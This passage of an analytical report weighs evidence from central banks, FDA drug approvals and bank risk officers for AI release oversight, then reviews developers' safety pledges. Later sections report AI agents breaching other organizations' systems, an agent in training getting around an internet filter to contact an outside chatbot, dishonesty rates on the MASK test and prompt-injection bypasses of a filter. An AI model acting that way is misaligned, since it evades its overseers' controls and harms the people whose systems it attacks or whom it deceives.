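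Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction, because they increase both the temptation to break a promise and the value of being trusted. Duffy and Heinemann argue that differences between versions of a game carry over outside the laboratory better than the exact numbers do. That is reasonable for the large gap between commitment and discretion, but harder to accept for the smaller advantage of committees, which may come from practice.

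None of these experiments tests Rogoff's proposal that a strict delegate helps. The container game could test it with one change to the policymaker's scoring formula. The release model's equations imply that the best delegate in that game would have a risk weight of about 3.6 instead of 0.5, and that average inflation would fall from 80 to about 46. The delegate would score about 4,600 points a round by the original formula, compared with 4,533 under commitment and 3,111 under discretion without reputation.

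A second version could let students choose the delegate's risk weight, which would show whether they pick a strict one when leniency costs them money. A third could let them pay to overrule the delegate after seeing the forecasts. If forecasts stayed low only when overruling was expensive, that would support McCallum's objection that a delegation is no more credible than the promise it replaces.

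## Statistical studies of central banks, drug regulators and bank risk officers

Central banks, drug regulators and bank risk officers have for decades made decisions that resemble an AI overseer's, with money and lives at stake. Researchers have compared strong overseers with weak ones and, less often, strict ones with lenient ones. But these overseers weren't assigned at random. A country or company that sets up a strong overseer may already be more cautious, so good results don't prove that the overseer caused them.

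### Independent central banks and inflation

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored central bank laws in up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They rated 16 features from 0 to 1 and combined the ratings into one index. The features included who can dismiss the governor, who wins a dispute over policy and how much the bank may lend to the government. Because practice can differ from the law, they also counted how often each bank's governor changed. The table gives some of their figures for the 1980s.

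| Country | Legal independence | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Switzerland | 0.64 | 0.2 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Chile | 0.46 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | 143% |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0 | 32% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 0.2 | 5% |

The inflation rates are logarithmic, so Argentina's 143 per cent means that prices roughly quadrupled each year.

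Industrial countries with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. By the study's estimate, annual inflation would have been about 3 percentage points lower under West Germany's central bank law than under Belgium's. In developing countries, legal independence made no measurable difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. The estimates imply that a country with 11 per cent inflation would see it rise to about 23 per cent if it went from changing its governor every five years to every two.

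Argentina's central bank governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Across all the countries studied, the legal term explained very little of the actual turnover. A ten-year contract for an AI overseer would therefore be weak evidence of independence. How long previous overseers stayed, and why they left, would be better evidence.

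High inflation probably causes some of the turnover among central bank governors. Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade predicted more changes of governor in the next, and that frequent changes of governor predicted higher inflation. A government may blame the governor for inflation, or find a discredited bank easier to pressure. Similarly, if AI companies dismissed overseers after bad releases, a simple comparison of overseer turnover with release outcomes would exaggerate the harm done by weak overseers.

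*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and also found higher and more variable inflation where politicians controlled the central bank. It found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, or how much these varied. Independence seemed to lower inflation without making growth or unemployment worse or more variable. This is hard to reconcile with Rogoff's model, in which a strict central banker lowers inflation but lets employment swing more. The effect on employment may have been too small to detect in 16 countries, or independent central bankers may not have been especially strict.

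The evidence for this result was weak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007), a review for the US Congress, Alesina and Summers relied on scatter diagrams and did not allow for other causes of inflation. The review describes later work by Jeffrey Fuhrer, who found that independence alone explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in inflation in the same countries. When he allowed for other economic conditions, the link was no longer statistically significant.

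Campillo and Miron, whose work the review also covers, found by contrast that independence had a large effect on inflation in 18 high-income countries, even after controlling for political instability, openness to trade and income per person. They used data only from 1973 to 1994. Many earlier studies included the 1950s and 1960s, when fixed exchange rates limited what any central bank could do, regardless of its legal independence. Campillo and Miron's period is therefore better suited to the question, though 18 countries is a small sample.

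### Whether opposition to inflation explains both

Adam Posen thought the early studies had missed the underlying cause. In his view, a central bank stays independent only if a powerful group defends it when fighting inflation becomes painful, and banks and other financial firms are best placed to do so. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he built an index of how effectively a country's financial sector could oppose inflation. A country scored higher if it was a federation, if its legislature had fewer parties, if its banks could also sell securities or insurance, and if someone other than the central bank supervised those banks.

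Posen tested the index on 17 rich countries over four decades. Countries with higher scores had more independent central banks and lower inflation, by 1.3 percentage points a year for a typical difference in score. Once he controlled for the score, central bank independence no longer predicted inflation. He found a similar but weaker pattern in a sample of 32 countries that included developing ones.

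His index measures opposition to inflation only indirectly. Federations differ from other countries in many ways, and a government might move bank supervision out of the central bank as part of the same reform that makes the central bank independent. His estimate of independence's effect is also imprecise. In his simplest equation, moving from Belgium's law to West Germany's could plausibly lower inflation by up to 2.7 percentage points or raise it by up to 3. He showed that the early correlations were weak evidence that independence lowers inflation, but not that independence has no effect.

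Posen also pointed to several studies in which reducing inflation led to greater job losses in countries with independent central banks. If independence made a promise of low inflation credible, wages should adjust quickly and few people should lose their jobs. In later work, which the Congressional Research Service describes, he suggested that trust might increase job losses because people who expect stable prices are more willing to sign long contracts that fix wages and prices, so both adjust slowly. Customers who trust an AI overseer might likewise sign longer contracts, and an override would then harm them more.

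Posen's argument suggests that an AI overseer would need defenders during a costly delay. Insurers, business customers and security agencies all have reasons to defend it, but none has as much at stake in every decision as banks do in inflation. Until some group is willing to defend the overseer, a developer may ignore its charter, as some governments ignored their central bank laws.

### Later reviews and reforms

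Klomp and de Haan combined 59 studies of how central bank independence affects inflation in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010). They found strong publication bias, meaning that journals had published too many results showing an effect, but an effect remained after they corrected for this. They also concluded that the choice of independence index did not explain why the studies disagreed. An apparent earlier version of the paper describes the result for rich countries as sensitive to both the index and the period. The evidence that an effect exists therefore seems stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size.

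*Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Iwasaki and Uegaki, 2015) combined 282 estimates and found that central bank independence was associated with lower inflation both in formerly communist countries and elsewhere. Combining estimates reduces random error but can't correct flaws that the original studies share, which may include failing to account for political support for low inflation.

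Studying reforms gives better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can compare the same country before and after it changes its law. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* presents a dataset of such changes over the past five decades. Most of these reforms gave central banks more independence. Governments still choose when to reform, though, and they may do so when they have already decided to fight inflation.

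*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that reforms lowered inflation mainly in countries with intermediate limits on politicians' power. Governments under weak limits could ignore the new law, while those under strong limits were already pursuing fairly sound policies and had less to gain from reform. This suggests that a release gate would help most at a developer whose leadership faces some checks but not enough, and would do little at a company where one person can overrule everyone.

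Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who can no longer use one harmful policy turn to another, such as higher government spending. A developer that can't release a system early might similarly use it widely inside the company, or give it to thousands of customers as a "preview". The gate would appear to work, but people would face much the same risk.

### Strict central bankers and independent ones

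The worked model of early release implies that the overseer should be strict, but most studies of central banks measure independence or combine it with strictness. The difference matters because an independent overseer can be lenient and a strict one may have no power. Cukierman and colleagues included a separate measure of how firmly the law required the bank to put stable prices first, which they linked to Rogoff's idea of a strict central banker. This measure did not add significantly to their explanation of inflation.

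In rich countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect of the law. A central bank that can refuse to lend doesn't have to print money to cover the government's deficit. In a 2010 speech, *When Central Banks Buy Bonds*, Posen likewise argued that the power to refuse a demand to buy government bonds matters, but that differences in official mandates don't predict differences in inflation. He pointed out that the Swiss and American central banks have both kept inflation low despite having several goals.

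These findings are a reason to give an AI overseer a usable veto rather than a stern mission statement, but they are weak evidence against strictness itself. Only West Germany and the Philippines had laws that put price stability first without qualification, so Cukierman and colleagues had little variation to study. A mandate may also be a poor measure of how strict the people carrying it out are.

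Individual policymakers' views are a more direct measure. At the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Hawks on the committee worry more about inflation, and doves worry more about jobs. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, studied every member since 1951 and found that the inflation members had lived through helped predict their votes and the tone of their speeches. The members' average experience of inflation also helped explain the interest rate the committee chose, even after accounting for economic conditions.

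Bordo and Istrefi (2023), in *Perceived FOMC*, found that graduates of universities linked to the Chicago school of economics were more likely to be hawks. Doves had more often attended strongly Keynesian universities and been born in times of high unemployment. A developer could therefore learn something about a candidate's strictness from their career, such as whether they had dealt with a serious product failure, but nobody has tested which experiences make an AI overseer strict.

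Comparing periods with many hawks to periods with few can mislead, because a US president may appoint hawks when inflation is already a problem. Hack, Istrefi and Meier (2024), in *Identification of Systematic Monetary Policy*, addressed this by using the committee's voting rotation. Four of its twelve votes rotate each year among the presidents of eleven regional Federal Reserve banks on a fixed schedule, so the committee can become more hawkish just because it is a particular bank's turn to vote.

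They used classifications of members from news archives and studied how the economy responded to unexpected military spending between 1960 and 2014. The table shows the effect of news that such spending would rise by 1 per cent of national income over five years.

| | Two more doves than average | Two more hawks than average |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in quarterly output | Up 0.7% | Down 0.3% |
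| Output gained per extra dollar of government spending | 2 to 3 dollars | None, or a loss |
| Interest rates | Below their starting level for over two years, then a sharp rise | Up by as much as half a percentage point within two years |

The hawkish committees also kept expected inflation lower. This is good evidence that strict and lenient decision-makers respond differently to the same event, as the worked model assumes.

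The study does not test the model's main prediction, that strictness lowers the average bias. A change of voters lasts one year and everyone knows about it in advance, whereas people sign wage contracts with a longer run of decisions in mind. The study doesn't test the cost of strictness either. In Rogoff's model, that cost comes from events such as a jump in oil prices, which raise inflation and reduce employment. Extra military spending raises both, so a strict central bank can limit both at once.

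Some members may also be classified as hawks in news archives because of how they voted. A president without a vote can still speak at meetings, which probably makes the estimated effect of votes too small. Even so, this study separates strictness from independence better than the comparisons between countries do, because the institution and its legal powers stay the same while the voters change.

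### Drug approvals close to a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell a new drug, so it resembles an AI release gate more closely than a central bank setting interest rates does. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, in return for meeting deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before these deadlines.

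One study compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. For the deadline group, the odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, the odds of a severe new safety warning were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that the manufacturer stopped selling a version of the drug were 3.3 times as high. If 1 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, about 5 per cent of the deadline group would be.

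Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are very uncertain. The true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.3 and 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the study's data and conclusion in the journal that published it. Difficult applications take longer and may end up near the deadline for that reason, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the comparison group included drugs that took even longer.

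*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. This evidence is good enough to count against requiring an AI overseer to either approve a system or name a failed test by a fixed date. An overseer who runs out of time may approve a system because the remaining doubts are hard to express as a failed test. The rule would be safer if the overseer could extend the deadline once by publishing a reason.

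### How strict drug approval should be

The FDA's usual statistical standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat asked whether that standard is right for 25 of the deadliest diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). For each disease, they weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting one that works, using data on the death and disability the disease causes.

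For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best standard was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times as lenient as the usual one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, stricter than usual. By these calculations, the same regulator is too strict about some drugs and too lenient about others, so making it more or less cautious overall would fix one error but worsen the other.

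The results depend on how many of the drugs in trials work. Suppose half of them do, and a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time under the usual standard. About 3 per cent of approved drugs are then useless, compared with about 20 per cent under a 25 per cent standard. If only one drug in ten works, these figures rise to 20 per cent and 69 per cent. A lenient standard could itself reduce the share of drugs that work by encouraging companies to test less promising ones.

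Isakov and colleagues also treat the FDA as more rigid than it is. The agency often asks for two successful trials, and it accepts weaker evidence for some deadly diseases, so the gap between its practice and their ideal is probably smaller than the figures for pancreatic cancer suggest. Their method is still useful for AI because it requires the overseer to state how bad each kind of mistake would be.

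### The regulator's own reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's caution comes largely from protecting its reputation. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Her decision helped make the agency famous as a protector of patients. Approving a harmful drug can permanently damage that image, while the people harmed by a slow approval are often harder to identify.

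Patients waiting for a drug are easier to identify when they organize. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter analysed review times for 450 drugs. The FDA decided faster when a disease had more newspaper coverage and wealthier patient groups. But serious diseases attract more groups and more coverage, and an agency that cared only about patients would also review drugs for those diseases faster. Controlling for severity can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it.

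If Carpenter is right, an overseer's caution depends partly on who complains. This may make the FDA too strict, but it could make an AI overseer inside a company too lenient, because customers and sales staff complain about a delay immediately, while the victims of fraud or hacking may never learn which system the attacker used.

### Risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer is the closest parallel to an overseer inside an AI developer, because the company that profits from taking risks also appoints and pays the person who limits them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) studied just over 70 of the largest listed American banking groups from 1995 to 2010. Its index measured whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.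 It also measured how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, higher profits and smaller stock losses on their worst days. Over the whole period, banks with a stronger risk function one year had a lower risk of such extreme losses the next. The index measures the risk officer's standing in the company and captures little about how strict the officer was. The findings therefore support giving an overseer real power, but they can't show how much weight the overseer should put on risk.

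A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between banks. But a new, more cautious board could strengthen the risk function and cut risk in the same few years, in which case the comparison would overstate the risk officer's effect.

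Who the officer reports to may also matter. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive did better in the crisis. The same doubt about cautious boards applies, although outsiders can at least check a reporting line easily.

Appointing a risk officer can also increase risk. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that large American banks expanded their holdings of new and risky derivatives after creating the post. They suggest that risk officers wanted to maximize returns for a given level of risk and so favoured products that seemed to manage risk well. Traders may also have watched their own risks less closely because someone else was now responsible for them.

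The two findings are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the risk officer had, while Pernell and colleagues studied the creation of the post. If a developer appoints an overseer with little authority, its engineers may become less careful because they expect the overseer to catch mistakes, and the overseer may be unable to stop a release.

### What carries over to AI releases

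Researchers could study central banks and drug regulators statistically because they had many cases to compare. Cukierman and colleagues had over 200 observations, each covering about a decade in one country, and the FDA approves dozens of new drugs in a typical year. The most capable AI systems come from a few companies that each make only a handful of major releases a year. If 5 per cent of carefully tested releases and 15 per cent of rushed ones caused a serious problem, a study would need about 140 releases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The early systems would be obsolete by the time anyone had collected that many.

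Harm from AI is also harder to measure. Inflation has an official figure, and the FDA records safety warnings and withdrawals, but if a criminal uses an AI system to write a fraud message, nobody may ever connect the loss to the system's release. In calm years, a bank with weak risk controls can look as safe as one with strong controls, and researchers needed the 2008 crisis to see much of the difference. Waiting for a comparable AI disaster would defeat the purpose of having an overseer.

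The comparison with drug regulation is weakest on testing. The 2.5 per cent standard for drugs has a clear meaning because a randomized trial compares similar groups of patients and has a known error rate. Nobody can yet give a comparable figure for the chance that a dangerous AI system will pass its tests, so an overseer can't borrow the FDA's standard of proof. A drug also keeps the same formula after approval, but a developer can update an AI system or connect it to new tools the following week, so approval would need to lapse after major changes.

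Findings about how organizations behave carry over better to AI, because they depend less on what the overseer is judging. Central bank governors lost their jobs despite legal terms of office, drug reviewers bunched their approvals before deadlines, and traders may have become less careful about risk once their bank had a risk officer. Staff at an AI company would probably react in similar ways. How strict an overseer should be depends on the harm from early and late releases, and none of these studies can provide an estimate of that harm for AI.

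A developer could produce some of the missing evidence itself. If it had several qualified overseers, it could assign each routine release to one of them by lot or on a fixed schedule, like the one the Federal Reserve uses to assign votes. Outsiders could then compare how long strict and lenient overseers delayed similar systems and what problems appeared afterwards. The comparison would take years to become precise, and it should exclude the most dangerous systems, which all of the best available overseers should review.

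## What AI developers promised about releases and what they did

The biggest AI developers have made public promises about testing and release since 2023, and some of those promises have become hard to keep. How the companies then behaved is a rough test of whether concern for reputation can make a developer keep its promises. Keeping an easy promise is little evidence of this, because a developer will do so whether or not it values outsiders' trust.

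### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which defined AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

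The exceptions were narrow. Anthropic could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. It also refused to treat equally dangerous models from other companies as a reason to lower a model's safety level, since that could start a race to the bottom.

The policy first became burdensome in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models carried little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. It switched on its level 3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy of this kind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes how the published goal got busy teams across the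 company to cooperate.

Anthropic was also revising the policy as it went along. The table lists some of the changes recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | What Anthropic loosened or dropped | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three | Frequent tests left teams too little time to improve them |
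| 2.1, March 2025 | The promise to define tests for the next level before reaching the current one | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by outside users was the likelier danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause whatever rivals do | Total risk depends on every developer |

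Each reason is plausible on its own, but versions 2.1 and 2.2 removed requirements within about two months of when those requirements would have applied. Karnofsky says some people at Anthropic had understood level 3 to include protection against sophisticated employees, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

Version 2.1 also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The company had rejected similar reasoning in 2023.

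### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0. Tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, though it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

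Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, possibly lasting years. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to find that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because finding otherwise would have triggered the pause. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Karnofsky is defending the change, but his account fits the theory that harsher consequences give a developer more reason to slant its reports.

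New evidence explains part of the decision. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on the level 3 safeguards, a large randomized trial had still not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high. But under version 2.1, Anthropic already had to treat a model as above a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it. Ambiguous test results therefore led Anthropic to adopt the costly safeguards sooner. This made the promise harder to keep, but what it required was still clear.

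Pressure from rivals explains more than a loss of interest in pausing does. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, if the company has a significant lead and can't yet show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all of them can make strong arguments that they have contained that risk. A company that had lost interest in pausing would have less reason to keep these conditional promises. However, the promises may require little of the company. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how capable or safe competitors' models are, and he rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of these commitments as low.

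There are also signs of time inconsistency, because the exception in Anthropic's original promise was much narrower. By 2026 the pledge had already brought much of its benefit, but most of the burden of keeping it was still to come. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the pledge, and Anthropic credits the principles behind such policies with helping to shape early AI laws.

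Karnofsky rejects this reading. He says he always saw the first version as a draft, and he blames Anthropic for letting people think it had bound itself. Outsiders had good reason to believe it had. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, describes the first version as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic expected competition to make a pause very damaging to the company, and its 2023 promise didn't allow for this.

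Reputation seems to have affected when Anthropic withdrew the promise. Karnofsky opposed waiting until a pause was due, because dropping the promise at the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. The rewrite took about a year of work, which Jensen's model would count as a burden of changing a delegation. This burden slowed the change but did not prevent it. Anthropic then issued three more versions by the end of May 2026.

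### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

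Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but OpenAI would not break a promise by using it, because it stated the exception in advance. Under Kydland and Prescott's theory, planners should do this for circumstances they can foresee. Customers and regulators could take the exception into account from the start, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's later change.

The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold. It would be judging whether an adjustment adds little risk just when a rival's launch had given it the most reason to avoid delay. One company's use of such a clause can also trigger another's. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, so a single careless release could have allowed both companies to lower their safeguards. The duty to announce any adjustment is the most useful part, because outsiders can react only to changes they know about.

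### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in promising to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that it had nevertheless released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. xAI gave no reason and didn't answer Fortune's questions. It had earlier published xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), which left the thresholds for misuse to a future version. The finished framework and a model card for Grok 4, with its test results, both appeared on 20 August, more than a month after the release. Without a stated reason, nobody can tell whether haste, rivalry or indifference caused the delay.

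xAI's framework (2025) required a model's dishonesty rate to be below one half on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions, before release. Each question puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and testers separately find out what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model contradicts its own consistent belief.

Grok 4's rate was 43 per cent. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 49 per cent for the next version when it reasoned before answering and 46 per cent when it didn't. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27 per cent, but on a modified version of the test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. All three models met the August 2025 condition.

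Grok 4.1 barely met the condition. If its true rate was 49 per cent and the questions were a random sample, a repeat of the test would give 50 per cent or more about a quarter of the time. xAI never had to delay a release to meet the condition, so the case is a poor test of whether reputation makes developers keep their promises. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. Even a strict limit on this test might therefore do little for safety.

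xAI's second threshold was harder to interpret. It required models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3 per cent of direct biology requests, but 20 per cent of those that used a technique called prompt injection to get past it. The framework doesn't say whether such attacks count, and the model itself might have refused some requests that the filter missed.

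If a developer had set no threshold for a test, it could release a model that did worse on that test than an earlier one. For example, xAI released Grok 4.20 although it carried out 30 per cent of the malicious tasks in a test called AgentHarm, compared with 14 per cent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1.

### Scores on the White House commitments

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their public conduct against these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

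The high scores suggest that the most prominent companies do more to keep their promises, or at least to show that they have kept them. But the study relies on public information, so a company that tests carefully and publishes little gets a low score. The commitments are often vague, and the White House set up no system to monitor them. The scores also don't distinguish promises that are easy to keep from those that delay a launch, so a company could score well and still release early when the stakes were highest.

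### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Selected organizations, including Mozilla, could use the model to fix their own software.

No published promise appears to have required this. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed cyber attacks among the capabilities still under assessment and mentioned phased release only as something to consider. Version 3.0 set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber attacks. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April 2026 with the same main sections. The remaining promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead covers only models that meet its definition of highly capable.

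New evidence best explains why Anthropic used its discretion to wait. The model could find serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers could have used it to do the same. Its decision counts against the view that developers without binding promises always release as soon as they can. Anthropic probably gave up less by waiting than it would have in a full pause, because it could still give the model to selected users, continue its research and gain a reputation for care. It might choose differently if a rival were about to release a similar model to everyone.

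### The training pauses of summer 2026

Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

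Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and that it paused whatever internal work on the model didn't meet stronger controls. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

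OpenAI halted work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that by the 25th OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the release of Astra's successor.

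New evidence prompted all of these pauses. The August limits on Astra come closest to fulfilling an earlier promise, because the Preparedness Framework is meant to match safeguards to a model's capabilities. The other pauses followed incidents, and Anthropic had withdrawn its general pause pledge five months earlier. Rivals Meta and xAI both released models in the second week of August, so OpenAI accepted at least some competitive disadvantage.

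It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from reputation. Hugging Face had already made the July attack public, and a company that continued as before would have faced angry customers and regulators. The early pauses, which lasted only weeks, are evidence that developers will stop briefly after a visible failure. Anthropic promised much more in 2023, when it committed to stopping before such a failure happened.

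### The calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that step, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days later, ETV Bharat reported, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

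Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Neither launch broke a promise, because Amodei had called for coordination and hadn't offered to stop alone. OpenAI did pause in September, but this followed its own security failures, so the pause is weak evidence that the essay changed anything.

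On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord, which sets no speed limit. By 7 October the leaders who wanted a slower pace had not announced a common limit either. The companies' behaviour fits the theory of conditional promises, because each took the step that would delay it little and put off the more demanding one until others would join.

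### Whether broken promises cost anything

Anthropic's customers did not visibly punish it for version 3.0. Its revenue run rate, a month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, rose after February 2026 and passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters. The company might have grown faster if it had kept the pledge, but there is no way to observe what would have happened. Demand for AI was growing so quickly that it could have hidden a substantial loss of trust. Many customers may also have bought Claude without knowing about the pledge, so they would have had no reason to leave when Anthropic dropped it.

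Investors seem to have been forgiving too. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion dollars, up from 852 billion in March, even though its agents had attacked Hugging Face in between. But the attack was a security failure, and investors might react differently to a broken promise.

The clearest penalty was criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted safety promises from any AI company. Such general distrust would also hurt developers that had kept their promises, which gives each developer less reason to keep them. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, but one resignation seven months after the revision is weak evidence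 that it drove staff away.

Political pressure increased in 2026, mostly after visible harm. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers. The revision may still affect regulation later. Karnofsky acknowledges that regulators could conclude from version 3.0 that they can't leave safety to the companies, and he thinks they would be right.

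Some outsiders had never fully believed the promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that they had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If customers and regulators had shared that view since 2023, the pledge would have won Anthropic little trust, so Anthropic would have had little to lose by withdrawing it.

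## Who holds the release decision inside AI companies

At most of the largest AI developers, senior executives decide whether to release a model, with advice from safety staff. OpenAI is formally an exception, because a committee of the nonprofit that controls it can stop a release. The committee's chair has testified that it twice asked for a delay, but OpenAI hasn't said which models were involved or what evidence the committee had.

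### OpenAI's advisory group and its committee

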